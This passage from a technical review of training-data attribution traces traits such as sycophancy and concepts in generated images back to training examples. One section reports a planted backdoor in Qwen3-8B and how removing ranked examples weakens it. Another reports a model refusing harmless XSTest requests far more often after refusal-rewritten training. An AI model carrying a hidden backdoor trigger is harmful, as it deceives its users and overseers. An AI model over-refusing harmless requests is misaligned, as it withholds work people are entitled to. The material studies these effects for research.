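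This is good evidence that the probe doesn't need any particular gorilla. But the researchers refitted only the probe, so the result doesn't show which images taught the network to represent sex. Removing one gorilla at a time also can't detect a contribution that several gorillas share. The probe's training set included only five blackbacks (maturing males), but images of them were four times as common among the probe's most important examples as in the full training set. Removing all five together would test whether the probe depends on them as a group.

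### Tracing one concept in a generated image

Konz and colleagues attributed a concept that a classifier represents. *Concept-TRAK*, which its developers presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, attributes a concept that a diffusion model generates. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a network ε(x; c) predicts the noise in the image x, given a prompt c. The quantity of interest is the expected presence of the concept:

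p(concept) = E[p(concept | image)]

Global attribution takes the average over many generated images, while local attribution takes it over only one. If that one image shows a dog that looks like a bulldog, local attribution retrieves bulldogs, while global attribution retrieves dogs in general.

In practice, the method replaces this probability with a difference between two noise predictions:

δ = ε(x; "pencil drawing of Pikachu") − ε(x; "pencil drawing")

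Both prompts ask for a pencil drawing, so the subtraction removes most of the style and leaves the character. The loss for the concept is

L_concept = ‖stop[ε + λδ] − ε‖²

where "stop" means that the calculation treats the bracket as a constant. The gradient of this loss is −2λJᵀδ, where J is the Jacobian of the noise prediction with respect to the parameters. Concept Influence uses a gradient of the same form, Jᵀv. But v is a fixed direction in a hidden layer, while δ is a direction in the network's output and changes with each noisy image.

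*Concept-TRAK* also changes the training loss. Ordinary diffusion training compares the predicted noise with randomly drawn noise, so the gradient for one image varies from draw to draw. *Concept-TRAK* replaces δ with the direction that would bring the model's predicted clean image closer to the training image. It replaces the random noise with a fixed path from the training image to noise, and scales the gradient at each noise level to length 1.

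The developers tested whether the top ten training images contained the target concept. The training images in one dataset showed red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. Those in another showed faces, but no smiling men with glasses. The test images included these missing combinations, which the model had to compose from parts it had seen separately. Two of the baselines, DAS and D-TRAK, are attribution methods for whole images from diffusion models.

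| Test, with precision at 10 | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, combination in the training data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shapes, red triangle | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Faces, combination in the training data | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Faces, smiling man with glasses | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For a red triangle, DAS and D-TRAK had a precision of 1.00 for shape and 0.00 for colour, so they retrieved only blue triangles. A whole-image method can find the right colour only if images that match the output overall also happen to match its colour.

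The advantage is much smaller in the global setting, which is closer to attributing a trait such as sycophancy. When *Concept-TRAK* averaged the baselines' gradients over 256 generated images that shared the target concept but varied in other ways, every method compared scored 1.00 on faces. On shapes, D-TRAK scored 1.00 and the paper's own method scored 0.95. Averaging over varied outputs can therefore isolate a simple concept without a special target.

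Averaging failed when the outputs shared something besides the concept. In tests on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, all 256 images came from one prompt, such as a cat in the style of graffiti art. DAS scored 0.925 for the style but 0.000 for the animal, while Concept-TRAK scored 0.950 and 1.000. This supports the argument for Concept Influence, since sycophantic replies to similar questions also share a topic. It also suggests that an investigator should try averaging over more varied replies before concluding that ordinary influence can't isolate a trait.

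Much of the improvement may come from reducing noise in the gradients. In a test on 48 generated images, the researchers started with ordinary TRAK, changed one component at a time and measured recall at 10:

| Method | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TRAK | 0.040 |
| Add the concept loss | 0.261 |
| Add the new training loss | 0.335 |
| Add the fixed path to noise | 0.564 |
| Scale gradients to length 1 | 0.955 |

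The last two changes account for about two thirds of the gain, though making the changes in a different order might alter that share. Neither change is specific to concepts, so the comparison would be fairer if the whole-image methods used them too.

This recall test measured whether the method could find the example images from which a model had learned a new word. However, the developers had trained only the word's embedding, so the examples had never changed the model's weights. The other tests check whether retrieved images contain the concept, not whether the model learned it from them.

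*Concept-TRAK* gives two reasons for not retraining without the top-ranked images. Training one text-to-image model to even minimally meaningful quality takes about eight GPU-days, and the standard test requires dozens of models. The paper also argues that a model can reproduce a concept from a few examples, so the concept may survive until nearly all of its examples are removed. This is the diffuse explanation again, but the paper assumes it without a removal experiment to support it.

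### Heads that form later but still form

Chen, Luo and Pan removed training data and retrained language models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters. Their experiments test whether influence on part of a model can be used to identify data that affects how that part develops. They studied single attention heads, including induction heads, so the results don't directly test this for a direction that represents a trait.

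They scored all the training samples from the period when each head forms. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored about a million samples and selected the top 100,000. They then retrained the model with the original data order and random seeds, but either ignored the gradients of the selected samples or inserted extra copies of those samples.

Removing the samples delayed or weakened the head's development, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Another control for induction heads used inserted data that matched the selected samples on repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy and domain. The selected samples still had the larger effect, so the ranking captures more than a simple measure of repetition would.

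However, the induction heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed or duplicated the samples. The heads still developed when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during part of the period in which the heads form. Chen, Luo and Pan therefore call the formation of these heads a "collective property" of the training data.

The top 10% of samples nevertheless carried up to half of the total influence. Suppose a head forms once it has received a certain amount of training signal. Removing samples that supply half of that signal would roughly double the time the head takes to form, but it would still form. A small share of the data can therefore greatly change when something develops, with almost no effect on whether it develops.

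This suggests another explanation for the result on image classifiers. Konz and colleagues trained each network for 176 passes through the data and fitted their probes at the end. The top-ranked images might have helped the networks learn the concepts sooner, and networks trained without them could have caught up later using the remaining images. Fitting probes to checkpoints throughout training would show whether removing the top images delays learning.

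### Probe accuracy, generated images and trait scores

Probe accuracy can stay the same while a trait score rises, because a probe only has to distinguish the two kinds of response by their activations. Suppose flattering responses project to 5 on the sycophancy direction and plain ones to 1, so a probe with a threshold of 3 separates them. If fine-tuning raises the share of flattering responses from 5% to 50% without changing the projections, the probe's accuracy stays at 100%, while the average trait score might rise from 5 to 50.

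The language models in the fine-tuning experiments probably start out representing the trait but rarely expressing it, since steering with persona vectors works before any fine-tuning. Filtering the fine-tuning data can then change how often they express the trait, even if probe accuracy hardly changes.

The expected presence of a concept in generated images is much closer to a trait score. Replacing the images with responses and the image classifier with a judge model gives nearly the same quantity. But *Concept-TRAK* doesn't measure how this quantity changes after removing training data, so its results can't show whether the generated concept depends on a few images.

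Chen, Luo and Pan measured the strength of induction heads inside the model and how much better the model predicts tokens late in a long text than tokens near its start. Changing the data moved both measures in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, so a loss in one head doesn't mean that the model has lost the ability.

### Diffuse concepts and concentrated fine-tuning effects

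Filtering changes fine-tuned models much more than it changed the probes, and the amount of data removed doesn't explain the difference. Xiao and Aranguri removed 7.9% of OLMo 2's preference pairs and cut harmful compliance by 63%. Konz and colleagues removed almost the same share of their images and found no change. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the preference data changed whether OLMo 2 refused certain requests, while the image networks had to learn visual features from the image data.

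Nolting and colleagues give some evidence that fine-tuning builds on concepts the model already represents. A probe could identify a gorilla's sex about as well before fine-tuning as after it. Fine-tuning did change the direction the probe used, especially in later layers. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last.

The effect of removing examples also depends on how many support the behaviour. Suppose that n supporting examples give a concept a strength of n/(n + 100). With 10,000 examples the strength is 0.99, and removing half of them lowers it only to 0.98. With 100 examples it is 0.50, and removing half lowers it to 0.33. Pretraining data may contain a huge number of examples that support a common concept, while a fine-tuning dataset may contain few that support a new behaviour.

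Training time could have a similar effect. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass, which may have ended while the trait was still growing. If so, an example that mainly speeds up learning would affect the final trait score, but that effect might disappear in a longer run. Repeating their filtering experiment with several passes would test this.

Causes can also be spread across a single fine-tuning dataset and still differ in strength. In Paulo and colleagues' dataset of bad advice, no particular 5% of the examples was necessary, but some subsets of that size did far more damage than others.

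An investigator could test the main explanation by filtering the fine-tuning data, retraining the model, and measuring the trait score and the accuracy of a new probe, using the same held-out responses for every probe. If the trait score fell but probe accuracy didn't, the removed data would have changed how the model uses a concept it already had. If both fell, the model would have learned at least part of the concept from those examples.

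## How far a retraining check can be trusted

Most of the evidence in the last three sections comes from changing the training data and retraining the model. Each run measures the effect of one kind of change under one training recipe. An attribution score may estimate the effect of a different change, so a retraining check can fail a good ranking or pass a poor one.

### Four changes to the training data

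Suppose a flattering reply ranks near the top for sycophancy. An investigator can ask how sycophancy would change in four cases:

- The reply is missing from the training data.
- A whole group of replies is missing, including this one.
- The reply counts slightly more or less in the training loss.
- A plain reply to the same prompt takes its place.

Influence functions estimate the effect of slightly changing a training example's weight, while filter-and-retrain experiments measure the effect of removing a group of examples. These effects can be very different, as further results from Li and colleagues' look-alike test show. For each method, they deleted the 500 highest-ranked examples, a tenth of the data, and retrained Qwen3-8B with three random seeds to try to remove the backdoor.

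| Examples removed | Share of planted examples removed | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80.9% |
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| LESS, aimed at the answer's lead over other choices | 23.7% | 80.3% |
| TracIn, aimed at the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, aimed at the answer's lead over other choices | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| All planted examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing 23.7% of the planted examples hardly changed the backdoor's success rate, while removing 74.7% lowered it as much as removing all of them. If every example contributed equally and their effects added up, removing 23.7% would have lowered the rate by about 18 points. The backdoor seems to need a minimum number of examples, so removing any single one would probably change nothing. This retraining check also can't distinguish a method that finds three quarters of the planted examples from one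 that finds them all.

Results near the threshold were unstable. The 56.3% has a spread of ±35.4 points across seeds, partly because the share of planted examples removed also varied. LESS aimed at the whole response removed only 11.3% of the planted examples, about as many as random selection, yet the average success rate fell to 62.0%, with a spread of ±29.4 points. If the spread is a standard deviation, these figures fit two runs near 79% and one near 28%, and anyone who had trained only with the seed that gave 28% would have reported that the removal worked.

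Li and colleagues describe every influence score by three choices: the behaviour it measures, the change to the data and the training process that follows. They tested each choice on a classifier of clothing images that is simple enough to solve almost exactly. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of examples the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. Removing an example gave nearly the same ranking as very slightly raising its weight (0.980). With a much larger increase in weight, agreement fell to 0.771. Agreement was 0.408 between rankings based on the loss and on the model's score for the correct class, and 0.043 between rankings based on a single gradient step and on the influence function's estimate of full re-optimisation.

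These choices can determine which method looks better. Li and colleagues mislabelled 20% of a set of training images and used two methods to find them, with a small set of correctly labelled images as the target. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve and, in brackets, the gain in test accuracy after removing the top 10% and retraining.

| Method | Target: loss | Target: score for the correct class |
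|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.535 (+1.4 points) | 0.421 (+0.1) |
| TracIn | 0.349 (+1.1) | 0.602 (+3.2) |

Whether influence functions or TracIn is better at finding the mislabelled images depends on which of the two targets is used. A comparison that used only the loss would have given the wrong ranking for anyone who can choose the target.

Retraining can separately check whether Concept Influence predicts the change in activation along v and whether that activation controls the behaviour. The score estimates the change on particular queries, so an investigator can retrain with slightly different weights on the training examples and measure the activation on the same queries. If the measured change doesn't match the prediction, the estimate is inaccurate. If it matches but the trait score doesn't move, the estimate is accurate but the activation doesn't control the behaviour.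 Measuring only the trait score after filtering can't distinguish between these two failures.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once instead of only the top of the list. An investigator trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data and measures the behaviour. The attribution method predicts each outcome by adding up the scores τᵢ of the examples in the subset:

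prediction(S) = Σ_{i∈S} τᵢ

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outcomes. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

Suppose two methods score four training examples, A, B, C and D. Method 1 gives them scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and method 2 gives them 4, −1, 0 and 2. Training on four subsets of these examples produces the trait scores in the last column.

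| Subset | Method 1 predicts | Method 2 predicts | Measured trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 3 | 40 |
| A, C | 3 | 4 | 22 |
| B, D | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| C, D | −1 | 2 | 10 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σdⱼ²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of subsets and dⱼ is the difference between the predicted and measured rank of subset j. Here n is 4. Method 1 swaps the two middle subsets, so its correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The rank differences for method 2 are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so its correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0.

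Both methods rank A first, so removing the top example and retraining would give them identical results, even though one orders the subsets well and the other no better than chance. Top-k removal is a weaker test of a whole ranking because it depends only on which examples fall above the cut-off, not on how they are ordered on either side of it. Real tests need many more than four subsets, since a random ordering of four scores at least 0.8 one time in six.

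The LDS is less reliable when the important examples are rare. A random half of Li and colleagues' data would contain about 250 of the 500 planted examples, give or take 11. Almost no subset would lose enough of them to disable the backdoor, so the outcomes would vary mostly by chance. Top-k removal can disable it because it removes the top-ranked examples together. An investigator can combine some of the strengths of both methods by adding subsets to the LDS that deliberately leave out a quarter, half or all of the top-ranked examples.

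### Deleting a response or rewriting it

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting training examples with replacing the same examples. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by influence on the log-probability of 300 abstaining replies, then took 1,600 examples (2.5%) from each end of the ranking.

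Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither change had a reliably larger effect than the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Using 800 or 3,200 examples instead didn't produce a clear trend.

Luo and colleagues then kept the prompts and replaced the responses with stock refusals to answer. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

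| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The experiment was repeated on OLMo2-7B, with refusal of harmful requests as the concept. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the model's safety score was 79.2% with unchanged data, 78.4% after deleting the examples at either end of the ranking, and 76.3% after deleting random examples. Rewriting the top-ranked responses as refusals raised the score to 88.0%, while rewriting random examples gave 79.5%. However, the score on XSTest, which penalises refusing harmless requests, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

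Ranking the examples didn't always work better than choosing them at random. When Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to comply instead, the WildJailbreak score fell to 33.4% with top-ranked examples and 34.6% with random ones. The ranking made a clear difference on the HarmBench benchmark, where the score was 41.6% with top-ranked examples and 63.1% with random ones.

A large effect from rewriting an example doesn't show that the original caused the behaviour. One bottom-ranked prompt asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response answers confidently. Replacing that response with an abstention creates a new training example for the same kind of question used in the test. Any method that finds such prompts could produce this effect, and Luo and colleagues didn't include a text search among the selection methods they compared.

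Luo and colleagues included a concept direction, a linear probe for unanswerable questions, and rewrote the examples that projected most strongly onto it. Rewriting them to teach the model to comply worked about as well as using influence-selected examples, but rewriting them to teach it to abstain added little. They suggest that many of these examples already contained abstentions. A concept method may therefore find examples that show a trait and still look useless when it is tested by rewriting those examples to increase the trait.

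Filtering is closer than rewriting to what Concept Influence estimates, because filtering and Concept Influence both concern the original responses. But filtering can fail either because the ranking is poor or because the remaining data teaches the same thing. In Kowal and colleagues' half-flawed datasets, an investigator could help separate these explanations by replacing the top-ranked flawed answers with sound answers to the same prompts, which keeps the topics and the amount of data fixed. The new answers have an effect of their own, so the control would be to replace the same number of randomly chosen flawed answers in the same way.

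### The training recipe changes the answer

A score that is accurate for one training run can also be useless for another. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. They attributed the loss on held-out arithmetic problems to training examples using MAGIC, which differentiates this loss back through every optimizer step. In principle, this gives the exact effect that a tiny change in an example's weight would have on that run.

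Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. Limiting the size of the gradients fixed the overflow, but the predictions were still poor, with an LDS of 0.17 for one seed and 0.22 for the other. With 12 subsets per seed, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

Lee and colleagues had much more success when they attributed short stretches of training. They started from a saved checkpoint, removed 1% of the new data at a time and retrained in the same order. For a model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS over 100 steps was between 0.86 and 0.99 at four stages of training. For one with 86 million, the result depended heavily on the settings:

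| Training steps | Text blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Exact derivatives don't guarantee good predictions over a long training run, though the experiments don't fully separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the batch size. The dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, which takes less compute, scored only −0.08 to 0.21 on the same kind of test.

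Even the accurate rankings applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, optimizer or damping but kept the same text blocks, the rankings correlated at −0.01 to 0.09, and when they changed the seed, at 0.00 to 0.08. A retraining check that fixes the seed and data order can therefore validate a list of examples that another run of the same recipe wouldn't share. Paulo and colleagues' fine-tuning runs agreed with each other much more closely, which suggests that runs diverge less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, but this needs checking for each new recipe.

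Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, but they were also 2.4 times as common among the most harmful 5%, so the top of the ranking alone did not show their net effect. To measure it, Lee and colleagues deleted each type of data and retrained with three seeds. The model solved none of the 200 test problems without worked examples, 126 without isolated arithmetic facts, and 148 after random deletion. Worked examples share the test's format, so part of their effect may come from teaching the format rather than the arithmetic.

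### Simulating subsets by steering

The LDS needs a trained model for every subset, which is rarely practical for a large model. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, replace these models with small adjustments to one frozen model. They assign the training examples to overlapping subsets and learn an adjustment for each subset k:

õₖ(x) = o(x) + B(h(x)) aₖ

Here o(x) contains the frozen model's scores for each possible next token, h(x) is an activation, B is a small network shared by all subsets, and aₖ is a matrix specific to subset k. Training rewards an adjustment for improving predictions on its own subset without changing predictions on other examples. It also encourages the effects of different subsets to add up.

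For a new query, the method applies each adjustment, measures the change in loss and works out which examples best explain the changes. Suppose the subsets {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, D} and {C, D} lower the loss by 2, 2, 0 and 0. Scores of (2, 0, 0, 0) for A, B, C and D fit these results, but so do (1, 1, 1, −1). The method selects scores whose absolute values have a small sum, so it attributes the whole effect to A. This is reasonable if only a few examples matter, but it would mislead for a trait learned equally from thousands of examples.

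Dagli and colleagues' training objective uses no retrained models, although they describe the adjustments as fitted to the results of retraining. The adjustments are therefore a simulation and need their own check. The researchers tested their method with 500 queries on four pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 data subsets to set the outcomes for the LDS. It scored 0.158 to 0.179. The best alternative, AirRep, which compares learned representations of text, scored 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models.

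These correlations are too low to replace a final retraining test, though they could help to choose which subsets to retrain on. The LDS is an independent check only if the outcomes come from separately trained models. Simulated outcomes would favour a method whose training rewards additive effects. The approach also needs changing for a concept target, because the adjustments change the output scores but not the activation along v. An investigator could instead measure the log-probability of responses that show the trait.

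### A protocol for a concept direction

The following checks would test a concept method on a fine-tuned model:

1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Choose the direction, layer, queries and number of examples to remove before retraining. Keep at least one domain out of all these choices. For sycophancy, this could mean building the direction from medical and political questions and testing on feedback about essays.
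2. **Compare with random and lexical rankings.** Remove random sets of the same size, and sets chosen by word overlap with the queries and by response length. Dagli and colleagues show why a lexical control matters. They planted copies of mathematics problems in training data, and AirRep found 89.8% of the copies that the model had memorised and 94.2% of those it hadn't. It was matching text, whether or not the text had affected the model.
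3. **Repeat the method with random directions.** Use several vectors of the same length as v, and others built by shuffling the labels of the responses that produced v. Keep the queries the same. If Concept Influence does as well with these vectors, its success comes from the queries or from general properties of the examples, and the concept adds nothing.
4. **Remove examples from both ends.** Use several sizes, since a behaviour with a threshold may not respond to a small removal.
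5. **Train with several seeds.** Use the same set of seeds for every ranking and report each run, because an average can hide one run that behaves differently. Recompute the scores on a second fine-tuned model to see whether the ranking itself is stable.
6. **Measure the trait without the direction.** Have a judge model rate new responses in the held-out domain, and have people check a sample. The judge should not be the one that picked the queries. If v partly represents bold type, filtering by v could lower the projection just by making the model use less bold type. Add a capability test to check that the retrained model hasn't simply learned less.

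If there is enough compute, the LDS can test the rest of the ranking, using the trait score as the outcome. A method that passes the removal tests but has an LDS near zero may still be useful for filtering, though its scores for individual examples would be unreliable.

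## What each method costs

Kowal and colleagues timed their four scores on 1,000 examples from the opinions data. The last column of the table multiplies their times by 1,000 to estimate the time for a million examples, assuming the same hardware and examples of similar length.

| Score | Time for 1,000 examples | Speed relative to ordinary influence | Estimate for a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
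| Vector filter | 57 s | 20.4 times as fast | 16 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 s | 8.2 times as fast | 39 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | about the same | 13.5 days |
| Ordinary influence | 1,161 s | – | 13.4 days |

Concept Influence took nine seconds longer than ordinary influence. It saves no time because both methods need a parameter gradient for every training example and differ only in the query. The projection scores are faster because they don't use those gradients.

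The timings leave out the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues estimated their EK-FAC matrices from 5,000 examples, each of which needs at least one gradient. At 1.17 seconds per example, this would take 1.6 hours, five times as long as scoring 1,000 examples. It would add about half a percent to the time for scoring a million. The timings therefore make the gradient-based methods look much faster than they are on a small dataset, but not on a large one. Kowal and colleagues also save the matrices to disk and reuse them in later runs with the same settings.

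### Where the time goes

The vector filter needs one forward pass per example, in which the model processes the whole training response at once. The pass can stop at the layer v comes from, so a direction at layer 20 of Qwen's 28 needs less than three quarters of a full pass.

Projection difference also needs the model's own response. Generating it takes a separate pass through the network for each token, which is the main reason projection difference took 85 seconds longer than the vector filter.

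Gradient-based scores add a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A gradient should therefore take about three times as long as a forward pass, but Concept Influence took 20 times as long as the vector filter. Batching may explain part of the difference. Kowal and colleagues computed gradients for one example at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently, and they don't give the batch size for the projection scores. Each gradient also has hundreds of millions of entries, which take time to move through memory and multiply.

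Better software might narrow this gap. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) computed, compressed and saved gradients for a model with 32 billion parameters in 0.247 seconds per example. That is about a fifth of the time Kowal and colleagues needed for a much smaller model, though Heo and colleagues used different data and a recent GPU, Nvidia's B200.

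### Asking about a second concept

An investigator who has ranked a million examples by sycophancy and saved the activations can use the vector filter to rank them by "evil" with only one new dot product per example. An activation with 4,096 entries takes 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry, so a million take about 8 gigabytes. If the new direction comes from a different layer, the investigator needs activations from that layer too. Saving all 32 layers of a model like Llama 3.1 8B would take about 260 gigabytes.

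Projection difference needs two saved activations per example, but the model only has to generate its responses once, so generation time matters less as the investigator studies more concepts. Both projection scores use the model from before fine-tuning, so the saved activations remain valid if the investigator later fine-tunes that model on a different selection of the same examples.

For Concept Influence, computing the query gradient for a new concept takes little work, since it needs only a few responses and the Hessian approximation is already on disk. The training gradients don't depend on the concept either, so they could be reused, but they are hard to store. As Heo and colleagues note, one gradient for a model with eight billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. A million gradients would take 16 petabytes.

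An investigator who knows all the concepts in advance can avoid storing the training gradients by computing a query vector for each concept first. Each training gradient can then be discarded after taking its dot product with every query vector. Ten concepts then take little longer than one. If a new concept comes up later, the investigator has to recompute the gradients, which would take another 13.5 days at Kowal and colleagues' speed, unless compressed copies were saved.

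*Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces safety problems to training documents, compresses each layer's gradient by replacing a 32 × 32 matrix with the product of two vectors of length 32. This reduces storage from 1,024 numbers per layer to 64.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces this method and compares it with activation similarity and with LoGRA, which stores the whole matrix after random projection. The table gives the results for 1,000 queries on OLMo-3-7B. The quality score measures how much one extra training step on the retrieved examples raises the probability of the query's response.

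| Stored data | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 17 GiB | 7 s | 0.14 |
| LoGRA gradients | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55 |
| LoRIF gradients, smaller version | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50 |
| LoRIF gradients, larger version | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99 |

The queries were individual responses, so the low quality score for activations may not apply to a concept direction.

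Compression can also reduce accuracy. On GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, Li, Le and colleagues needed 20 hours to answer 487 queries by recomputing gradients with EK-FAC, and 211 seconds with stored LoGRA gradients. But the LDS was lower with LoGRA, at 0.31 compared with 0.39 for EK-FAC. Loading the stored gradients took about 96% of the 211 seconds, so smaller files save time.

Heo and colleagues compress further by keeping only the sign of each coordinate and one average magnitude per weight matrix. For example, the coordinates (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −0.5) become (+, −, +, −) with a magnitude of 0.5. With the query (2, −1, 1, 0), the true dot product is 2.4 and the compressed one is 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2. This compression reduces a gradient for the 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes, so a million examples take about 116 gigabytes.

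The method also needs a shared file of about one gigabyte for each weight matrix. The published sizes imply 448 matrices, so these files would take more space than the million compressed gradients. Preparing them took 18.4 minutes, on top of the time per example. The formula works for any differentiable target, including the activation along v, but Heo and colleagues tested it only on the loss for particular texts.

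### Timings from preference data and RepT

Xiao and Aranguri ranked 378,341 preference pairs. Their vector took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost $30, while LESS took 128 hours and cost $320. The judge model cost $500. On an RTX 4090, a cheaper GPU, the vector took 36 hours but cost about $10.

The vector is faster than LESS partly because of how many checkpoints LESS uses. If Xiao and Aranguri kept the original four, each response needed four forward and four backward passes. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, that is 12 times the arithmetic of a single forward pass, close to the measured ratio of 10.7. With one checkpoint, LESS might take only about three times as long as the vector, but its ranking could be less accurate.

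Li and colleagues timed RepT and other methods on Llama-2 models, using an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | 7B model, LoRA | 70B model, LoRA | 7B model, all parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 0.37 hours | 4.97 hours | 0.43 hours |
| LESS | 0.56 hours | 4.76 hours | 140 hours |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.52 hours | 5.14 hours | Out of memory |
| Influence functions | 20.11 hours | Out of memory | Out of memory |

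RepT needs a backward pass for each example but keeps only an activation and its gradient, about 14 kilobytes for the 7B model. A TracIn gradient takes 8 megabytes with LoRA, because only the small added matrices have gradients, and 25.1 gigabytes when all the parameters are trainable. LESS compresses each gradient to 32 kilobytes, but it first has to compute and project the full gradient, which probably explains the 140 hours.

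These results suggest that handling parameter gradients is the slow part, not the backward pass itself. The untested score −v · g should therefore take about as long to compute as RepT, which is a fraction of the time Concept Influence takes.

The timings from the three studies can't be combined into one ranking. Kowal and colleagues timed single responses and left out the Hessian, Xiao and Aranguri timed pairs of responses, and Li and colleagues timed methods on different models with much smaller LoRA matrices. Even for the same method, times can differ greatly between studies. If Li and colleagues timed the 5,000 examples from their test on harmful data, influence functions took 14.5 seconds per example, compared with 1.16 seconds in Kowal and colleagues' study. The implementations differ, and the longer time may include the Hessian and many more queries. Only comparisons within a study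 are informative, and even those depend on how well the researchers optimised each method.

### Costs outside the timings

Xiao and Aranguri describe their vector as over ten times cheaper than the alternatives "once trained", a figure that excludes the cost of building it. To select its 150 prompts, they sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 candidate prompts in each of the four test conditions, and had a judge model rate all 3.2 million responses. Ranking the preference data with a judge cost $500 for about 757,000 responses. At the same price per response, judging 3.2 million would cost about $2,100, or 70 times the cost of ranking the preference data with the finished vector.

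This is only a rough estimate, because the responses may differ in length. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it depends on the same search. Ranking the data with a judge needs none of this preparation, and may take the fewest resources for a single behaviour that is easy to describe. A more efficient search would also reduce the preparation needed for the vector. Xiao and Aranguri could have sampled the later checkpoint with the instruction first, then tested the other three conditions only on prompts that produced a toxic response. This would have saved up to three quarters of the responses.

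Concept Influence also needs a fine-tuned model. This requires no extra compute when an investigator is tracing a behaviour in an existing model, but it does when the aim is to screen a dataset before training on it. LESS needs only its short training run on a sample, equivalent to a fifth of one full pass over the data. Published speeds often omit such steps. For example, *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, excludes the training run and the time to load the model and data from its speed measurements.

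Checking a ranking by retraining can take longer than computing it. Xiao and Aranguri list 40 models retrained on modified data in their tables, and give the need for a full DPO run each time as a reason for studying only one behaviour. On a small dataset, the choice of ranking method may hardly affect the total time. Scoring 5,900 examples, the size of Paulo and colleagues' datasets of bad advice, would take about 1.9 hours at Concept Influence's measured speed. Comparing four rankings at three removal sizes with three seeds requires 36 training runs, which would take six hours even at ten minutes each, not counting evaluation.

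### Projections first, gradients on a shortlist

On a large dataset, an investigator can use a cheap score to choose which examples get gradients. With Kowal and colleagues' timings, a screen of a million examples would work as follows:

1. Score all the examples with the vector filter, which takes 16 hours.
2. Keep the top 5%, or 50,000 examples.
3. Score these with Concept Influence, which takes another 16 hours, and rank them by the result.

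The total is about 32 hours instead of 13.5 days, plus the time for the Hessian. Using projection difference in the first step would raise the total to about 56 hours.

If the vector filter keeps a harmless example, such as the wedding toast, Concept Influence can still rank it low in the second step, but it can't recover a harmful example that the filter dropped. If the filter keeps 60% of the responsible examples, the final list can't contain more than 60% of them, however accurate the gradients are.

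The screen would drop examples that cause the trait without showing it, and gradients are most useful for those examples. The clearest case is the flawed arithmetic, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. In the earlier example, a cutoff of 2 would keep the correct robbery answer, which scored 3, and drop the wrong hair-clip answer, which scored 1.4. The screen could drop insecure code for the same reason, or a long response with one harmful sentence. A screen that keeps only the top of the ranking also drops the examples that most suppress the trait, which an investigator may want to keep in the training data or add more of.

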